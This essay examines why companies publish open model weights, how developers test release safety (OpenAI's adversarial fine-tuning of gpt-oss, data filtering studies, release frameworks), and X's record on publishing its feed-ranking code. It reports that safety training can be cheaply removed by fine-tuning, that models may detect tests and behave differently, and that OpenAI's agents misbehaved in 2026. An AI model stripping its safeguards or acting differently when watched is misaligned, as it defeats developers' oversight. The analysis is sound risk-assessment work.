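Meta has explained its choices more fully than most companies. In its 2024 case for openness, quoted by Jamison and Yu, it said that "selling access to AI models isn’t our business model". Meta earns its money from advertising on its social platforms, so it could give models away without undercutting its main product. Zuckerberg had also said in 2023 that he did not expect LLaMA to bring in much revenue in the near term.

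By July 2025 Zuckerberg had become more cautious, writing in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights. Although Meta had attributed its caution to new safety concerns, it is reasonable to infer a commercial motive, since a company that offers an API has more to lose from free copies than one that doesn't.

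Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026, when Zuckerberg said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. According to *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026), Zuckerberg presented this as a challenge to Chinese open models and a way to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Neil Shah, an outside analyst, gave more specific commercial reasons. He saw unmet demand for non-Chinese open models, and said small models running on people's own devices would let Meta compete with Google and Microsoft without paying for cloud computing.

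The licence for the open version of Muse Spark suggests that Meta had not fully returned to its 2024 position. According to Lambert, it requires inference services with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement, as Kimi K3's does. Meta can therefore attract developers while keeping some control over the companies most able to sell its model.

The motives usually attributed to Chinese developers are mostly inferred. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* suggests that open models may help them compete despite trade restrictions. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points to Chinese industrial policy, an explanation it acknowledges is speculative, and, if the distillation claims are true, to the money saved by building on closed companies' spending.

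DeepSeek is affiliated with a hedge fund and sold access to R1 very cheaply, while Moonshot depends on selling its models and charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also better than any earlier open-weight model, so Habibi's theory would predict that a small company like Moonshot would keep it closed. Moonshot's shortage of chips and the conditions in its licence may explain why it released the weights. The attention from the release may also have been valuable, since the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $30 billion.

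Alibaba fits the theory more easily. It publishes many Qwen models but charges companies to run them on Alibaba Cloud. It kept some of its strongest models closed, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025. The free models can bring customers to the cloud business, and the closed ones give those customers a reason to pay Alibaba because other providers don't offer them.

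## Safety tests and the decision to release weights

A company with good commercial reasons to publish a model's weights still has to decide whether doing so is safe. It can't take the weights back, so it has to find most of the problems before release.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models OpenAI released that August, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made users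 switch to it.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's files. Bengio and colleagues consider deletion a significant barrier to casual misuse, but it doesn't affect copies that people have saved or uploaded elsewhere. Developers who have built products on the weights also inherit any flaws, and they may never install a fix.

A hosted service can screen requests and answers with separate filters, but anyone who runs the weights privately can leave those filters out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't much more durable, because users can retrain the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it with harmless data. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove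 safeguards, but a single person who does so can share the altered model with others.

Developers can't see what people do with released weights, because the model runs on someone else's computer. They also can't check who the users are, look for signs of misuse or close accounts, as they can when they run the model on their own servers.

Closed models can have these problems too. Researchers have removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could do anything that a user of open weights can, though as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this.

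### The marginal-risk argument

Developers often defend a release by arguing that it adds little to the risks that already exist. The argument has four premises:

1. The right comparison is with what people could do if the developer kept this model private.
2. People who want to cause harm already have other tools, including earlier open-weight models.
3. The new model would help them only slightly more than those tools do.
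4. Publishing the weights has benefits that a hosted service would not.

If all four are true, withholding the model gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary.

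The first premise is reasonable for a single decision. The second depends on which tools the new model is compared with. A rival's open-weight model is a fair comparison because an attacker could alter it in the same ways, but a closed model is less clearly fair because its provider may notice the misuse and ban the user. Releasing the weights of a model that matches the best closed one therefore adds more risk than you would expect from their equal test scores.

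The main objection to the argument is that small additions accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers agree never to publish a model that scores more than 3 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous knowledge. The best open-weight model scores 50, and experts consider 60 dangerous. Successive releases at 53, 56, 59 and 62 would all follow the rule, and each developer could truthfully say that its release made little difference, but the last would be above the danger level.

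A fixed maximum score of 60 would stop the fourth release, so developers need to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. But a maximum works only if every capable developer follows it. If one company publishes a model that scores 62, another can argue that releasing its own model with the same score adds no further risk.

Supporters of openness reply that public weights also help defenders and researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own systems to look for flaws or respond to an attack, without depending on a few closed providers. Some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights. The release of DeepSeek R1's weights, for example, let independent safety researchers study a model close to the best available at the time.

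The argument that open weights also help defenders is more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology. Defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find a software flaw, then fix it. Defence against a disease depends on slower physical measures, such as vaccines, stockpiles and screening of DNA orders. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

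Defenders also don't always need public weights. Google's Big Sleep, an internal AI agent that searches for software flaws, reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit one in 2025. A developer could also give weights only to selected researchers, but it would probably choose people and institutions it already knew rather than the small security teams and researchers in poorer countries who have the most to gain from an open download.

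### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and training code. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

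As Solaiman describes, OpenAI used the nine months to do research, both on its own and with outside partners. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers found text from the largest version slightly more convincing than text from the previous version, and outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the largest version's output, but the company did not think this was accurate enough to rely on alone.

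It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be much use to people with bad intentions. Two researchers from Brown University also published a replica of the largest version in August, about three months before OpenAI released the original. A staged release gives the developer time to learn only as long as nobody else can publish an equivalent model.

Releasing progressively larger versions of a model has another weakness because a small version may lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous. More recent proposals for staged releases usually keep the model the same and gradually widen access to it. Solaiman notes that staged releases have no standard timetable and that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

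### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025, after a delay it attributed to safety concerns. Developers of open models had usually tested whether the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead examined how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss.

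OpenAI's researchers imagined someone with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then altered gpt-oss-120b to produce versions that no longer refused requests and were as capable as the team could make them in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

The team compared the biology results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It compared the cybersecurity results only with those of o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

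| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests used by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse | Not compared |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a slightly different figure for practical biological knowledge, with gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3, but the two models were close by either figure.

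The altered model beat the estimated score of human experts on some written biology questions but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. They mostly failed because they managed time and tools badly, which extra security training would not necessarily fix.

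OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models, but did not substantially advance them. Wallace and colleagues report that this finding, along with other evidence, contributed to the decision to release the weights. OpenAI based its reasoning on two comparisons. The altered version of gpt-oss was close to existing open models, and on average it was no better than a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability threshold.

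This was a much better test than asking the released version harmful questions, but its results could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI altered its own model but not the rival open models, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI's specialised training data was limited and its tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

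The altered model also came close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology, roughly matching o3 on SecureBio's tests. By then OpenAI had launched a more capable system, ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology as a precaution. SecureBio ran some tests jointly with OpenAI and others gave feedback, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the final decision.

The conclusion about cybersecurity applies only to gpt-oss and the models of its time. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well below High. Just over a year later, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a developer will probably soon have to decide whether to publish a model that OpenAI would consider too dangerous to release without strong safeguards.

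### Filtering the training data

People can remove safeguards that a developer adds after training, so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on the same general collection of text, with different amounts of biology removed.

The team first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged those that contained enough of them to need further checks. A small AI model could then examine the flagged documents, to avoid removing harmless biology. In the strictest version, the team skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training set. Even with the second check, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

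The filtered models had much less knowledge of the biology in question and did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 steps. The models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

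Even with the filter, a model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies the relevant document, for example through a search tool. The team reduced this problem by adding a second kind of safeguard, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

Filtering also seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with advanced biology but not to write abusive text. Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than either, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

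Filtering gave less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of ineffective filtering. I think it is weak evidence against strict filtering, since a model can learn a lot from the remaining half.

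The more serious question is how hard it would be to reverse a strict filter. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with and without proteins from viruses.

Filtering worked better as the models grew. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and the researchers could not confirm a loss in several others.

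Restoring the lost abilities took $47 to $79 of computing time in the most expensive case. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that was less than half a percent of the computing originally used to train the model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

Both figures are for an attacker who already has suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues had it because they had removed it themselves. For language models, getting the data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to create, even though the material was fairly harmless. Text about real weapons would be harder to collect and require more expertise.

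Filtering is therefore likely to stop an amateur with a small budget but not a well-funded organisation, which could also publish its altered model for amateurs to use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) still considers filtering safer than relying on safeguards available after training. That seems right, since filtering costs the developer little, but the developer shouldn't assume that a filtered model will stay safe.

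### Two proposals for deciding when to publish

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also called Zhipu. The framework covers only open-weight models near the leading edge, so that makers of small or specialised models don't face the same burden.

Under the framework, a developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification and how well society could cope with the harm. It then tests altered versions of the model, gives auditors full access to the weights and compares the results with existing models. The assessment puts the model in one of three zones:

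| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people alter the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Open access in stages, limit it to approved users, or offer a hosted service while deciding about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a set limit, for example in biology or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone the release |

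Developers should repeat the affected tests after any important change to training, tools or release method. They should also periodically review whether a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk. This review addresses the main objection to the marginal-risk argument.

The framework calls for lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, but leaves much of the assessment to the developer's overall judgment. Two companies could reasonably put the same model in different zones, and each would have a commercial reason to prefer green. The framework also leaves out the risk of people losing control of a model, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. This omission seems unwise. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved in 2026, the company could stop them because it controlled the computers they were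 running on.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposed a simpler system of tiers in July 2025, shortly before gpt-oss came out. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank limits access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

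Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to lead in setting thresholds and test methods. This would be a better check on commercial pressure than letting each developer evaluate itself, but the institutes have different priorities and would have to agree on common standards. Developers would also have to pay for vetting and security, and a single leak could still make the weights public, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

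In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), Barrett, Newman and colleagues recommend that developers offer hosted or restricted access first and publish weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm. Developers would find many ordinary faults this way, but they would learn less about deliberate misuse, because a hosted service has filters and monitoring that no longer apply once people can download the weights.

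### What developers do in practice

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the closest match to these proposals. According to Tse and colleagues, the company was concerned that people could use the model for harmful as well as legitimate purposes. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, since Z.AI staff helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which doesn't give the test results.

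More than a year before Tse and colleagues published their framework, OpenAI ran the worst-case tests they now consider necessary. Its paper on gpt-oss describes outside testing but no period of public access before the company released the weights.

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, has announced a similar policy. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* commits the company to thorough safety tests, staged releases and support for defenders. When the company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, it also previewed a smaller version but withheld its weights until testing was finished, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

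Holding back the smaller model's weights during tests is a sensible precaution, but it is an odd way to stage a release, because the company had already published the larger model. The smaller one may simply have been behind schedule. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) also found the model card much shorter than those of other American AI companies, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the tests.

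Other developers have adopted only parts of the process. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025 without publicly assessing it against its own safety framework, although the framework didn't require a public assessment. As of July 2025, Mistral had a system for screening inputs but no published framework for testing dangerous capabilities. *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025, nearly eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. Alibaba published a separate model, Qwen3Guard, that screens requests and answers. It is useful to developers who want a safe product, but using it is optional.

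Without a common test, outsiders can't easily tell whether one company is too cautious or another too careless. Özcan and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic offered only as a hosted service and flagged as a possible weapons risk, with an update to R1 that DeepSeek published with open weights. The updated R1 scored higher on a combined set of general benchmarks. This shows that neither a model's overall score nor its developer's caution is enough to compare the risks, though it doesn't show that the two models were equally useful for making weapons.

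The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* repeats the institute's call for a tiered approach, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems. Some proposals go further and would ban certain releases by law.

### What tests before release cannot show

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have missed it. Testing altered versions of the model reduces this uncertainty, but nobody can try every alteration. Tse and colleagues add that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

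Most tests also measure only part of what an attacker would need. OpenAI's biology tests were mostly harmless questions about difficult steps in laboratory work. A beginner might be unable to carry out those steps even with help from a model that scores well. A model could also score poorly on a few tests and still help with other steps.

The same weights can become more capable after release, because other developers can connect them to better search tools or to software that divides a long task among several agents. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and acknowledged that more elaborate ones might have improved the results. A developer can repeat its tests as tools improve, but it can't withdraw a model whose weights it has already released.

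Developers may not test for some harmful uses of their models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. Tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, such as those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, would not measure the risk of synthetic child sexual abuse material.

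After a release, developers can search public hosting sites for altered versions and compare them with misuse of similar hosted models. Researchers are working on hidden marks in the weights that would identify a model's origin, although people can remove current marks with some effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for better tracing tools because developers can't rely on prevention alone once the weights are public.

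Someone who downloads a model and runs it offline may leave no evidence for these tools to find. A small number of reports of serious harm could therefore mean either that misuse is rare or that nobody has noticed it.

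## X's promise to publish its feed-ranking code every four weeks

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, opens on a feed called "For You", which mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from other accounts. In 2023, a few months after buying the company, Elon Musk promised to let the public see how it chooses those posts. He promised this again in January and July 2026. The January promise is the easiest to check because Musk gave a deadline for the first release and an interval for the updates.

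### The 2023 release

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published part of its recommendation code on GitHub, in a repository called twitter/the-algorithm. Fortune (2023) reported that a company blog post explained the general method, in which a program called Home Mixer gathered tweets from several sources and a machine-learning model then scored them. One critic told Fortune that the release was a "political declaration" and would not help developers build a better Twitter. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by the researcher Sol Messing, describes the code as highly redacted and incomplete but reports no sign that the published parts were fake.

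People did learn specifics from the release, for example that Twitter valued a reply at 27 retweets and a reply that the author answered at 75. According to an analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter also multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four, but this did not mean two to four times as many readers. The effect on readership depended on how users responded, which only Twitter could measure.

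Musk had promised regular updates, but two reports indicate that they didn't happen. Social Media Today wrote in August 2026 that the company never updated the 2023 code. BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* describes the repository as having gone dormant, which is safer wording because it allows for a few early changes.

### The January promise and its first deadline

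On 10 January 2026, Musk wrote that X would open-source its new algorithm in seven days, including all the code that decides which posts and advertisements people see. He said X would repeat this every four weeks, with "comprehensive developer notes" on what had changed. Before the code appeared, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin publicly questioned whether X could meet that standard.

X appears to have released the code on 20 January, after its 17 January deadline, although BeInCrypto gives the 17th as the release date. PPC Land (2026) found a single commit in the new repository, xai-org/x-algorithm, dated 20 January, and SQ Magazine (2026) also gives that date. X's engineering team announced the release at 04:40 UTC on 20 January, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID number. In California it was still the evening of the 19th.

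BeInCrypto probably mistook the deadline for the launch date. X therefore released the first version about three days late, a short delay compared with later ones.

### What the January version left out

The January code builds a feed in stages. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches for posts from everyone else. X then removes duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. Phoenix next uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to estimate how likely this user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. The actions include liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post. X combines the estimates into one score:

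score = sum of (weight of action × probability of action)

X gives helpful actions positive weights and hostile ones negative weights. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of strangers' posts, sorts the list and finally checks it for spam and violent material.

X published this formula without the weights, so readers could see that replies counted, but not whether a reply counted more than a like. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X withheld the weights "for security reasons", although Twitter had published the equivalent numbers in 2023.

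PPC Land reported that the repository also had no trained model, training data, tests or working examples, and no documentation on how X ranks or sells advertisements, which Musk had explicitly promised to cover. X described the published model as "representative" of the one it used internally, apart from some changes for running at scale. Because X published everything in one commit, outsiders could not see how the system had developed.

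Researchers were mostly unimpressed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that X's "redacted" release gave people the false impression that they could use it to audit the platform. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, had the code but not the model that the algorithm needs to run. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data can produce biased rankings even if the rest of the code is neutral.

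Thickstun also objects that X now leaves more decisions to neural networks, which even X's engineers may not understand, though Twitter already used a machine-learning model to score tweets in 2023. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint about weights, which X could address by publishing a short list of numbers. Gregor Wiedemann made a similar point about neural networks in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, arguing that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas the newer version leaves the selection to a transformer.

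Musk defended the release by saying that no other social media company does this. Engadget agrees that X is the only major network to publish parts of its recommendation code. That makes X more open than its competitors, but it still left out parts that Musk had promised.

### Eleven deadlines by December 2026

If one update was due every 28 days after 20 January, eleven were due by 5 December 2026. The table shows whether X updated the code in the four weeks before each deadline.

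| Update due | Known updates in the preceding four weeks |
|---|---|
| 17 February | None |
| 17 March | None |
| 14 April | None |
| 12 May | None |
| 9 June | 15 May |
| 7 July | None found |
| 4 August | None found |
| 1 September | 13 August |
| 29 September | Late September |
| 27 October | Mid-October |
| 24 November | Early November, 19 November, 24 November |

X met five of the eleven deadlines. Counting from 17 January would move each deadline forward by three days and give the same result.

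All six misses came before the release of 13 August. Four months after Musk's promise, BeInCrypto found that the repository still had only one commit and no developer notes. Musk responded to criticism by again promising monthly updates with release notes. X published its second version on 15 May, 115 days after the first. In *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), LunarCrush, a company that sells social media data, counted two commits in the repository that day, so X had made no small updates in between unless it had erased them from the history. The next known release came 90 days later, on 13 August.

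X has updated the code much more often since then, and by early December it was publishing roughly once a week rather than every four weeks, as Musk had promised. The main evidence is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread posted on 3 December by the X user Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of Claude. Mick lists changes to one of the weights in late September, mid-October, early November and on 2 December, and other changes on 19 and 24 November. The early December release changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines.

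The record for the autumn depends heavily on one person's reading, Mick's, and some of the dates in it are approximate. The late September change may have come just after the deadline on the 29th, but X met that deadline either way, because SpaceXAI's list of public repositories had already shown an update to x-algorithm on 10 September. The table could also be missing a small update in June or July, since press reports tend to cover only large releases. Neither problem affects the four misses before 15 May.

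X updated the code frequently in the autumn, but the releases it missed earlier still matter. Anyone who studied the feed in April was using code from January and couldn't tell how much X had changed since. By November, though, the updates showed that X had not abandoned its promise, although people might have concluded in May that it had.

X's developer notes are useful but seem to fall short of the "comprehensive" ones Musk promised. The May release came with a list of seven changes. For the later updates, Mick quotes short descriptions that X wrote for individual labels and rules, but still compares versions to explain what changed.

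### What X added in May and August

A third-party copy of the repository, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), preserves X's notes on the May version. X added a script that runs the whole process, from finding posts to ranking them, and a small trained version of Phoenix to run it with. The small model has two transformer layers and takes up about 3 GB. X also added programs that classify posts as spam or rule violations, and a module that places advertisements in the feed and keeps them away from sensitive posts.

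LunarCrush gave the release to three chatbots, and all three said the missing action weights mattered most for an audit. Chatbots often make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little to the researchers' earlier criticism. But LunarCrush itself rightly objected that people could inspect the design but couldn't test any claim about the feed's behavior against the real model.

The August version was 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), the most detailed account, reports that X published the working weights, the rules for hiding posts, its spam and abuse scoring, and the code it uses to train and run the full version of Phoenix. X also supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations so people could experiment without X's computers.

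The programming languages also suggest that the August version was much broader than May's. The May code was entirely in Rust and Python. In August, about 24% was in Scala and nearly 8% in Java, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*.

| Part | January | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action weights | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Trained model | None | Small demonstration model | Code for the full model, with small configurations to run |
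| Training code | None | None | Published |
| Training data | None | None | Synthetic data only |
| Advertising code | None documented | Placement of ads | No reported code for choosing ads |
| Filters | Basic structure | Spam and content classifiers | Labels and rules for hiding posts |

The August version fully answered the complaint about missing weights. It partly answered Lazzaroni, who could now train and run a small imitation of the system but still couldn't reproduce the rankings that X's users see. It did not answer Foroughifar's concern about bias, because researchers can't use synthetic data to check whether the real data is biased. Thickstun's objection that the most important decisions happen inside a neural network would remain however much code X published.

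X also appears not to have kept its promise about advertising. Its May notes describe where ads are placed in the feed, but not how X chooses which company's ad to show. X described the August release as code that affects the visibility of posts. A Slashdot reader asked whether that code was enough to work out how X chooses ads, and nobody in the discussion had an answer.

X also became more willing to accept changes from outsiders. Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, told TechCrunch that engineers would consider them. SpaceXAI refuses to consider outside changes to Grok Build.

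### Reading the published weights

These are some of the August weights that Antipov lists:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

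On 14 August, a day after the release, X added an explanation that the weights apply to the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not to the number of people who have already done it. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. X was correcting some users who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

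Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the score. The possible report subtracts 234 × 0.00002 = 0.00468, less than half as much. The large negative weight on reports lets a rare but serious reaction still affect the total.

Critics quoted by BeInCrypto had feared that groups of bots could suppress an account by reporting it. In its comments on the August code, X states that a report affects ranking only if the person reporting the post saw it in their home feed, and that it mainly affects recommendations to users with similar behavior. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect. X had not given such a specific answer before, though outsiders have to trust that the live system follows the same rule.

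In January, X said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, along with most heuristics. The August settings still included many hand-set rules. X halves an author's score each time the author appears again in a feed, down to a quarter of the original, and multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It also lifts some posts by little-known authors to around 15th or 16th place. These rules act on the neural network's output, so X's claim about the network's inputs could still be true. But readers could easily have taken it to mean that people no longer adjusted the rankings by hand.

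Regular updates let outsiders follow such rules as they change. The new-author boost had a limit of 1,000 followers in the August settings and, according to Mick, 50,000 in December. But anyone who follows a single number can get the direction of a change wrong. The penalty for "not interested" rose 29% over the same period, from 43.2 to 55.72, but the weight of a like rose faster, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes fell from 86.4 to 78.7.

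The published filters help explain why some authors suddenly stop gaining new readers. X can label a post so that the author's followers can see it but it isn't recommended to anyone else. When X released the August code, it also began testing a page called Under the Hood, where users can download a summary of the labels X has applied to their accounts and posts in the past month. The test covered a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had ten or more recent posts.

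Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) found the tool useful in principle but hard to use, because it supplies mostly aggregate statistics in a raw data file. A user may learn that X restricted some posts without learning which ones. Still, the labels come from X's live system, so they provide evidence of what X did to an account, which the repository alone can't.

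### The promise to open all of X's code

On 15 July 2026, the day SpaceXAI published Grok Build, Musk promised that X would open-source its entire codebase "with no exceptions" once it had finished checking the code for security vulnerabilities, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that X would also invite outside reviewers to confirm that its running system matches the public code.

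X has made clear what it will release but not when. Only X can tell when its security review is finished, so outsiders can't say the release is late. The review is sensible, since attackers will read the code too. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

"No exceptions" is also hard to take literally, because the entire codebase would include X's defenses against spammers and hackers, as well as its advertising, payment and messaging systems. In January X had withheld a short list of weights on security grounds. A promise to publish everything except passwords and a few named defenses would have been easier to believe.

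The August release came 29 days later. X called it "another major step" and limited it to the code behind the For You feed, so it did not fulfil the July promise. On 3 December, almost five months after the promise, Mick found that even the ranking code was still incomplete because X had left out a switch controlling one of the new rules.

Pensler reports that X let some researchers, whom it did not name, look at the August code before its release. They could have noticed missing or confusing parts, but early access to the code alone would not have shown them what runs on X's servers.

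### Why public code cannot prove what X runs

X ranks posts on its own computers and sends users only the finished feed, so they can't compile the public code and run that instead, as users of Grok Build can. X could publish one program and run another, and users could rarely tell from the feed.

X can cause a mismatch without falsifying any code, because the same program can produce different feeds if X changes its settings. For example, X had written a rule that removes the points for predicted replies from posts that push people to reply, and its servers had begun looking up the labels the rule needs. Mick thought the rule was probably active but couldn't confirm it because the switch was missing. Some settings also differ between groups of users because X runs experiments, so a published value can be correct for one person and wrong for another.

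The trained model creates a larger gap, because two copies of Phoenix with identical code will rank posts differently if X trained them on different data. To reproduce a user's feed at a given moment, even someone with the real model would need that user's private history and the pool of posts available then.

The public code can't settle whether X artificially boosts Musk's posts. One Slashdot commenter cited research in which views of his posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, and took this as evidence of a boost. Another replied that the endorsement was major news and would have attracted readers anyway. Even if the public code contains no boost for Musk, X could still apply one through a private setting or a separate program. The code also can't show what X was running two years earlier.

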